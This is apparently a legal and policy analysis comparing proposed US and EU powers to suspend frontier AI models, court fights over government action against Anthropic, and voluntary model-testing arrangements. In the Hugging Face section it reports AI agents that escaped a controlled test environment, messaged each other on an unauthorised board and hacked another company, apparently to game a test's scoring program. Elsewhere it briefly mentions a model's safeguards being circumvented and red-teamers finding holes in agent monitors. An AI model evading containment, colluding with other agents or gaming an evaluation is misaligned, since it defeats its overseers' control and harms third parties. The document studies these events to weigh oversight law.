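|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (pending bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough at first | Immediately, if danger rules out notice | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| AEGIS Act (private draft) | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of mass harm from one of three causes | As fast as the judge acts | Reports mention no limit |
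| Senate negotiators' draft (no published text) | Government, subject to challenge in court | Model considered unsafe | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Loss of control, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | After the incident | Reports mention no limit |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | Serious and substantiated concern for mitigation measures; "necessary and appropriate" for withdrawal | No deadline | No limit |

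### Acting first or asking a judge first

The case for letting an official act without a court's approval is that a model can do harm before a court rules. A model that has broken into a network can copy itself or damage files within hours. A judge would also have to learn the technical background from experts who disagree, and some of the evidence might be classified. A week's delay may make an order useless, whereas the harm from a mistaken order is that the company loses some sales.

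The best evidence for involving a judge is what happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department acted without one. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model and got it to perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for everyone. Access to Fable 5 returned after 19 days.

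Commerce never publicly disclosed a specific threat. Anthropic argued that other available models could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that export controls were a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate. If the dispute had gone to court, a judge would have had to ask which side was right. Commerce instead ended it with a private agreement, which gave other developers no idea what might get their own models suspended.

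The FRONTIER Act would improve on this less than it seems to. The Secretary would have to tell the developer and Congress the basis for the order, but the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. A provisional order could last 45 days, long enough to cover the whole of a 19-day suspension. The public might therefore see no official reasons until the Secretary lifted the order, and none if it lapsed. Requiring the Secretary to publish provisional orders within a week, with the dangerous details removed, would be an easy improvement.

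A rough calculation shows when a judge is worth waiting for. Let *d* be the number of days a judge takes, *H* the expected harm from each day of delay, *q* the probability that the official's order is a mistake a judge would have caught, and *C* the cost of a mistaken order. Asking a judge first is better if

*q* × *C* > *d* × *H*.

Suppose the judge takes five days and a mistaken 45-day suspension of the pathogen model costs $300 million in sales. The first evaluator estimates expected losses of $4 billion a year, or about $11 million a day, so the delay costs about $55 million. Waiting for the judge is then worthwhile only if more than about 18% of such orders are mistakes. On the second evaluator's estimate of $100 million a year, the threshold is about 0.5%. People who disagree about how dangerous models are will therefore tend to disagree about whether to wait for a judge, even if they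 trust officials equally.

The answer is much clearer when an attack is under way. If escaped agents were doing $300 million of damage a day, a five-day delay would cost $1.5 billion, and waiting wouldn't be justified even if the order were certain to be a mistake of the kind above. The formula omits one drawback of acting first. If officials can suspend any company's main product on their own, every developer has a reason to stay on good terms with them, including those that never receive an order.

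American safety law uses both approaches. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out immediately. In most other workplaces, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the government to ask a federal judge for an order. If the government shows that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm, the judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days.

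The two approaches would work better together. The Secretary could suspend a model for seven days without a judge's approval, but only a judge could extend the suspension. For a danger that had existed for months, such as a weak filter with no known misuse, the Secretary would need a judge's approval first. The government could still act almost as quickly in urgent cases. It would also have had to defend the June suspension in court before it was half over.

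### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best real case for testing these texts. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that OpenAI revealed its models had left a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction. The models were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it involved two of its most advanced models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

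The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring program worked.

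No emergency power would have stopped the attack, because it ended a week before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. If OpenAI first had reason to believe on 20 July that it had lost control of the models, the FRONTIER Act would have required it to report the incident by 23 July. The AEGIS draft and the AI Kill Switch Act also require incident reports, but we would need their full definitions to tell whether this incident counts.

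An order could still have covered what OpenAI did next with the same models. For example, the Secretary could have barred the company from running them in cybersecurity tests until an outsider had confirmed that the agents couldn't reach the internet or each other. OpenAI could have kept using them for other work.

If the Secretary had served a provisional order on 23 July, OpenAI would have had until 2 August to apply for a hearing. The Secretary would have had to decide by 1 September, and the order would have lapsed on 6 September. METR's findings came out on day 34, early enough for the Secretary to use them in a final order, but they would have come too late if the investigation had taken two weeks longer.

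The Secretary would have needed to show a catastrophic risk to issue the order. The models' behaviour easily fits the definition, because they carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control. The scale of harm is much harder to prove, because the attack apparently injured nobody and its known damage was far below $1 billion. The Secretary would have had to show that a similar attack could do far more damage. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so agents able to tamper with those files might harm thousands of businesses at once. But the Secretary would have needed evidence of what the agents could have changed, as well as where they got in.

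The evidence on imminence would also have been mixed. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them, so no harm was obviously imminent. If the law requires only the danger to be imminent, and not the harm itself, the Secretary could argue that the models still existed and OpenAI was still using them. OpenAI could respond by citing *Meghrig*, where the Court held that the waste law didn't cover contamination that had already been cleaned up. The dispute would then depend on whether the containment worked. METR's finding about the agents' motive doesn't settle that. The agents don't seem to have wanted to do damage, but 700 of them attacked a company's systems over something as trivial as a test score.

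Most of this evidence was on OpenAI's computers. Unless regulations required more, the incident report would have needed to include little more than the date, the reason it counted as an incident and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary could have ordered an extra IVO assessment, which the bill expressly allows after a critical safety incident. The IVO could then have examined the logs and repeated the test in a sealed copy of the environment. But the bill sets no deadline for such an assessment, so the Under Secretary would have had to set one that left time for a final order.

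Under the AEGIS draft, Commerce would have faced the same problems of scale and imminence, and would have had to satisfy a judge on both before getting an order. The Senate negotiators' power, as Reuters described it, covered the release of models, so it might not have applied to an internal test. The European Commission could have demanded changes to models already on sale in the EU, but lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing.

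The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have been the easiest to use because, as TechRepublic describes it, a loss of control is a sufficient incident however little damage it does. The bill could still have failed in this case if it covers only deployed models, as Tom's Hardware suggests. The incident may have sped up the bill's introduction but can't have inspired its text, which has a drafting stamp of 13 July, a week before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents.

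A trigger without a damage threshold might cover brief, harmless escapes from a test, so it would be too broad for shutting down a product that millions of people use. It would be reasonable for a smaller power. After any loss of control, the law could let the Secretary restrict the kind of test or internal use that led to it for two weeks while an IVO checks the containment. Extending the restriction, or applying it to a model on sale, would still require proof of an imminent catastrophic risk.

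## Legal limits on the officials who enforce the rules

Officials who can stop a model may do so on weak evidence, or to punish a company they dislike. The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026 under statutes Congress wrote for other purposes. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Anthropic fought the label in court. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to halt the company's newest models, and the two sides settled the matter privately.

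### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop them, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

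Anthropic refused. That afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal designations followed in early March under two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) distinguished in a court brief. One, from 2010, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The other is a 2018 procurement act. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company has 60 days under that act to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. So Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March.

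On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction blocking the government's measures against Anthropic. She found that they were probably unlawful and appeared "designed to punish Anthropic" for criticising the Pentagon's position in the press, according to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*. She also saw no legitimate reason to infer that a company so open about its restrictions might become a saboteur.

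Her final ruling, on 27 August, went further, holding that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a hearing beforehand, and violated the 2010 statute, which requires the secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Nothing in the government's files showed which measures Hegseth had considered. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the memo's author emailed Anthropic's chief executive about their contract talks, writing "I think we are very close here".

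The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation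 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts applied different definitions. The 2010 statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 act concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling, because the 2018 act doesn't require a bad motive. Under the majority's reading, though, a supplier that openly builds any limit into its product could count as a supply-chain risk, which seems far from what Congress intended.

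The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but the government-wide ban is no longer in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. The government had already appealed against the March injunction and was expected to appeal against the August ruling too, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

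### The June export-control order

The Commerce Department sent its order of 12 June as an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. The department has often used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government did not initially publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis.

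The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examined. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other was a rule against exports that might be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither fits the order well. The order covered every foreign national, so a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's office needed a licence. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software isn't one. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests Commerce didn't already have that power.

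On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Export-control law exempts Commerce from the usual court review for arbitrariness, which leaves challengers few other arguments.

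Officials have other powers they could use in similar ways. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use, lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other customers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. But the act protects the exchange of information, which is partly why federal judges blocked a ban on TikTok in 2020. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, though usually too slowly for an emergency. The government can also stop buying a company's products. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the Pentagon should have done that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

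### What the FRONTIER Act would add

After the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would create much of that process.

| | Export-control order of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act provisional order | FRONTIER Act final order |
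|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | In a private letter | Preliminary basis, given to the developer and Congress | Full written finding, published with redactions |
| Hearing | None before it took effect | Within 30 days of the developer's application | Follows the hearing, if the developer asked for one |
| Court review | No ordinary review for arbitrariness | None before a final order, except on some constitutional claims | Review for arbitrariness in one court |
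| Time limit | None | 45 days | 90 days, renewable |

At the hearing, the Secretary of Commerce must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase. In federal contracting it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is much less than proof at trial. The Secretary can appoint the hearing officer, who could be a subordinate. An officer from outside the department would make the hearing more credible with little downside.

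The Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order, and the bill makes no exception for classified material. If the best evidence on the pathogen model came from an intercepted message, the Secretary would have to show the company the message or base the order on other evidence. Congress could instead let company lawyers with security clearances read such material.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The judge would decide only whether the Secretary had followed the law, considered the relevant evidence and explained the decision rationally, not whether suspending the model was the best decision. This review can still expose a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the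 census because the evidence showed it was contrived.

Delay is a bigger problem, because a final order under the bill lasts 90 days and courts can take longer than that to rule. Judge Lin issued her injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, but took 171 days to reach a final ruling. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days, even on an expedited schedule. Without temporary relief, a developer may win only after the order has expired. But the bill lets the court suspend a final order "only if the court determines" that it is unlawful. To issue her injunction, Judge Lin had to find only that the measures were probably unlawful. Congress should let the court suspend an order on the same finding.

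Congress would also hear within seven days how each order ended, and would get a report on all orders at least twice a year. Its committees could question the Secretary in public, though they couldn't lift an order.

### Up to 45 days without a court

Courts may not review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on certain constitutional claims. If the Secretary never issues a final order, courts can never hear any other challenge. The Secretary could suspend the pathogen model for 45 days, costing the company $300 million in sales, then let the order lapse without ever defending it before a judge.

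Some arguments favor delaying judicial review. Officials dealing with an attack need to spend their time on the attack, a judge would have little evidence to review in the first few days, and the bill bars repeated provisional orders on the same facts. These arguments support a delay of perhaps a week or two, but they do not justify protecting an order from review after it has lapsed.

The exception for constitutional claims covers only claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. Anthropic won in San Francisco by showing that officials had used their powers to punish its speech. That claim was about the officials' conduct rather than the statute, so a similar one seems to fall outside the exception. A developer could argue that the Secretary has no "authority" to retaliate, and courts are reluctant to read statutes as barring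 constitutional claims. But "no court shall have jurisdiction" is about as clear as Congress could be. Adding "or an order issued under it" after "this section" in the exception would let a developer bring a retaliation claim on the first day.

The bill also makes it a crime to defy a provisional order. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that if a criminal conviction depends on an official's earlier decision, the defendant must have had some meaningful chance of review. An executive prosecuted for defying an order that no court could review would therefore have a strong defence. The bar on review is meant to protect these orders, but it could make them harder to enforce.

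### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A limit imposed in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately, which is sooner than it could sue over a limit imposed under section 8.

The clause might not have prevented either of the 2026 episodes. The Pentagon said it worried that Claude would be unreliable in military systems, and Commerce cited emerging technology and foreign military intelligence. Anthropic would have had to prove, without published reasons, that the June order rested "in substantial part" on an imminent catastrophic risk.

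The clause also gives officials a reason to understate the danger. If Commerce thinks the pathogen model is dangerous but can't show that the risk is imminent, it can't use section 8. But the clause covers only imminent risks, so Commerce could still try export controls, with no hearing and no time limit. Officials would then face fewer safeguards when their evidence was weaker. Congress could fix this by extending the clause to any order that limits a particular company's model because of what the model can do. Commerce could still control exports through published rules that apply to every developer.

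Courts would probably uphold the clause even if a president objected that Congress can't restrict the commander-in-chief during an attack. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, and since then presidents' claims to emergency power have been weakest where Congress has forbidden the action. Courts might not uphold the clause where a model was attacking military systems.

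### Constitutional objections

**Due process.** A developer's best argument against a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act is that it could lose its main product before any hearing, then wait up to 30 days for a decision from the department that issued the order. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had shown no urgency to justify skipping a hearing. The government's best answer is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld orders closing dangerous mines without a prior hearing. But mine owners could ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days and then go to court. The FRONTIER Act is slower at each stage, so its provisional orders are more vulnerable to a due process challenge than its final ones.

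**Free speech.** Anthropic's retaliation claim rested on the company's criticism of the Pentagon, which was plainly speech, so it didn't depend on whether a model is speech. A developer challenging an ordinary safety order would have to argue that releasing a model is expression. It could cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The government would reply that it restricts what a model does, regardless of any opinions in its output. That reply works well for a model that breaks into networks, but less well for the pathogen model, where the danger lies in the information. The bill's exclusion helps the government here, because it prevents an order from resting on publicly accessible information.

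Developers could also object to being forced to publish reports. Courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled topics such as hate speech. A requirement to publish a developer's opinion on whether a risk is acceptable is easier to challenge than a requirement to publish a plain fact, such as the date of an incident.

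**Delegation to agencies.** In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges would therefore decide for themselves whether "imminent" describes the danger or the harm. Developers can argue that the word is too vague to give them warning and gives the Secretary too much power. The government can answer that Congress may still leave factual judgements to officials. If the Secretary estimated the annual probability of an outbreak at 1 in 500, a court would mostly defer to that estimate but decide for itself whether the risk is imminent. Clearer definitions in the statute would help both sides.

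**Delegation to private evaluators.** In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set binding terms for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission decided. The FRONTIER Act resembles the later scheme, because an IVO only refers a model and the Secretary decides whether to act. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court accepted a looser arrangement, in which a private company's financial projections took effect unless a federal agency intervened within 14 days. That ruling counts against a possible objection that a busy Secretary will approve whatever the experts recommend.

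If an IVO's adverse opinion automatically restricted a model, the law would be easier to challenge, because a private body would in effect be issuing orders. Giving the Under Secretary a few days to reject the opinion before it took effect would reduce that risk.

### Preemption as a limit on states

A developer that satisfies federal officials could still face legal action from any of the 50 state attorneys general. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases.

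The word "new" leaves it unclear whether the bill applies to existing state laws. California would argue that SB 53 isn't new because it predates the federal bill. A developer would reply that "new" means anything beyond the federal duties, and that the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them.

The developer's reading would leave a long gap between the end of the state duties and the start of the federal ones. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, California would have to stop enforcing its framework and reporting duties that day. The federal channel for incident reports might not open until 28 December, and developers wouldn't need a federal framework until July 2028. Congress could avoid the gap by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

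The clause would also protect companies that the rest of the bill doesn't cover, because it applies to anyone who builds an AI model, however small. A company that trained a model with half the threshold amount of compute would have no federal duty to report a theft of its weights, and a state couldn't impose one. But the list of subjects on which states couldn't legislate doesn't include a direct ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. New York could arguably restore the ban it removed from the RAISE Act, though a developer would say that the ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

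Anthropic's AEGIS Act is still a private draft, so outsiders can't check which state laws it would displace. If Anthropic publishes it, readers can check whether it lets states go beyond the federal duties, as Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act would.

The case for preemption is strongest where states ask for the same thing in slightly different ways. Reporting one incident to California and New York on different forms, with different deadlines, doesn't make anyone safer. Conflicting safety requirements would be worse, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. But duplicate reporting would cost the largest developers relatively little. If all 50 states required their own reports, at $200,000 a year per state, a developer would pay $10 million a year. The company with the pathogen model, whose products together bring in $47 billion a year, earns that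 much in about two hours. A developer that only just qualifies as large might find it a real burden, though it would be only about 3% of what such a company spends on AI.

The case against preemption is that federal officials might do nothing. The Under Secretary could write weak minimum requirements or never license an IVO, and the Secretary could decline every referral. State attorneys general who opted in could sue under the federal Act, but they couldn't enforce duties that federal officials never brought into effect. State laws would then be the only working safeguard, as they are now.

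Congress could reasonably override state reporting rules once a federal system is running, because uniform forms and deadlines are useful. It has much less reason to stop states from requiring stronger safeguards or independent audits, at least until federal officials have shown they will use their own powers. A state that went too far would still have to defend its law in court.

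## How voluntary access arrangements compare

Outsiders have tested American frontier models for several years without a federal statute, because developers let them. Some developers give government institutes access to their models, six companies have signed an accord with the president, and Anthropic has given six outsiders office space and access to its internal systems. The developers could have refused any of these arrangements without breaking the law.

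### CAISI and the UK institute

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute would get major new models before and after their public release.

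In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. So CAISI could probably test the pathogen model without its filter.

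The announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements" but no score that a model must reach and no power to delay a release. If CAISI agreed with the evaluator about the pathogen model, it could tell the company so, but the company could still release the model.

CAISI also serves as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that its evaluations are therefore not independent of industry influence, however rigorous they are. An agency that depends on companies' goodwill for access to their next models has a reason to avoid quarrels with them, even if it doesn't need their fees.

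The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, also relies on developers' consent. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to FedScoop. Anthropic's consent therefore gave two governments access to the results. Having two bodies also helps because they answer to different ministers, so an administration that silences one can't silence the other.

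### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the blogger thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, an earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and Trump cut this to 30.

Under the final text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose those partners. The public release may come later.

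The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the pathogen model would fall outside the order unless it was also good at hacking. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the government finds a covered model too dangerous.

The order's 30-day limit covers only part of the process. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission whom thezvi quotes, noted that the order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for the government's advice on trusted partners. If the NSA took three weeks to classify a model, used its 30 days, and then spent three weeks on the list of partners, the developer would wait more than ten weeks without the government exceeding any limit in the order. The developer also couldn't enforce the 30-day limit in court, because the order creates no legal rights against the government.

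Officials had until 1 August to design the framework. The White House then said it would keep it secret, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). On 9 September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

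The test questions should stay secret because a developer that knew them could train its model to fail. That reason doesn't apply to the threshold. De Mooy points out that export controls on encryption used published bit lengths for decades, so companies knew their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Dean Ball, another critic whom thezvi quotes, adds that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so the people training a model may not be able to find out whether the order covers it.

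### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later. But two people cited in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that as recently as 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

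On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, the non-profit evaluator, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

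Only METR has terms this generous. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may contest. In the highest, they also get employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If the company with the pathogen model copied these tiers, its evaluator might well start in the lowest, and the company could stop it from publishing the finding.

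Developers and evaluators have discussed further restrictions, such as having the developer's staff observe evaluators at work, or barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Leaks are a reasonable concern, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information (METR's *Updates*). But limiting evaluators to one company at a time would make it harder to compare developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot it ran early that year, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

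### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a one-page agreement between President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

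Under the accord, each company is supposed to have four layers of control. The first is a set of technical controls that monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are left to agree on standards among themselves.

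An external audit of the pathogen model would thus go to a committee of the company's own directors. Directors can stop a release, which CAISI can't. But they owe their duties to the company, and the accord gives them no test for how much risk to the public is too much.

The next table compares these arrangements with two enacted laws and one pending bill. The entries on ending a voluntary arrangement assume that the developer has no contractual duty to continue.

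| Arrangement | Who may look | At what | By what test | Who sees the result | What a bad result triggers | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | CAISI and other federal evaluators | Models before and after release, often without safeguards | National security risks, with no announced pass mark | Government and developer | Voluntary fixes | Developer or CAISI |
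| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary for developers) | NSA and other agencies | Covered models, for up to 30 days before partners get them | Classified cyber benchmark | Government, and developers "as appropriate" | Nothing in the order | Developer, by declining; any president, by revoking the order |
| UK institute's testing (voluntary) | Institute's staff | Models that developers supply | Institute's own tests | Developer and partner governments, sometimes the public | Advice | Developer or institute |
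| METR at Anthropic (voluntary) | Six METR employees | Most internal systems | METR's own judgement | Public, with narrow redactions | Publicity | Anthropic or METR |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Auditor the company works with | Company's safety controls | No common method | Board committee | A fix that the company is expected to make | Any signatory, for itself |
| California SB 53 (in force) | No outside evaluator | Published framework and reports | Company's own framework | Public, with redactions | Fine of up to $1 million, if the company broke the law | State legislature |
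| EU AI Act (in force) | AI Office or its experts | Models on the EU market, including weights and unfiltered versions | Compliance and systemic risk | Commission | Mitigation, restriction or recall, with fines for refusing | EU legislators |
| FRONTIER Act (pending bill) | IVO that the developer retains | Records, staff and systems, including internal models | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Under Secretary, and the public with redactions | Recommendations, or suspension if the risk is imminent | Congress |

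The voluntary arrangements compare well with statutes on access. METR sees more at Anthropic than California's law would let anyone see, and CAISI often receives unfiltered models, which the FRONTIER Act might not require developers to make. Statutes do more to determine what happens after a bad result and to limit who can withdraw.

### What voluntary testing has changed

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Outsiders can't tell how many of these evaluations found something serious. CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). De Mooy notes that in June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its assessments.

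Some results did become public before then. In September 2025, NIST (2025) pointed to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements they had made after research by CAISI and the UK institute. OpenAI wrote that it had fixed two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, within one business day of hearing about them. Few regulators could get a correction that fast by issuing an order.

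METR publishes much more. Between October 2025 and early November 2026 it listed ten reviews or tests of a particular company's models, methods or monitoring systems. In two of them, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents for misbehavior, and found new vulnerabilities both times. Seven of the ten concern Anthropic and three concern OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in the joint pilot, but none of the ten is about them or xAI.

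The clearest adverse finding among them came in May 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR judged that the evidence didn't support this conclusion. Much of the evidence came from a survey about the model's use, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

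METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had appeared since the model's release. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published both its original review and an updated one. So the finding led to a better argument for a model already on sale, but didn't require any change to the model.

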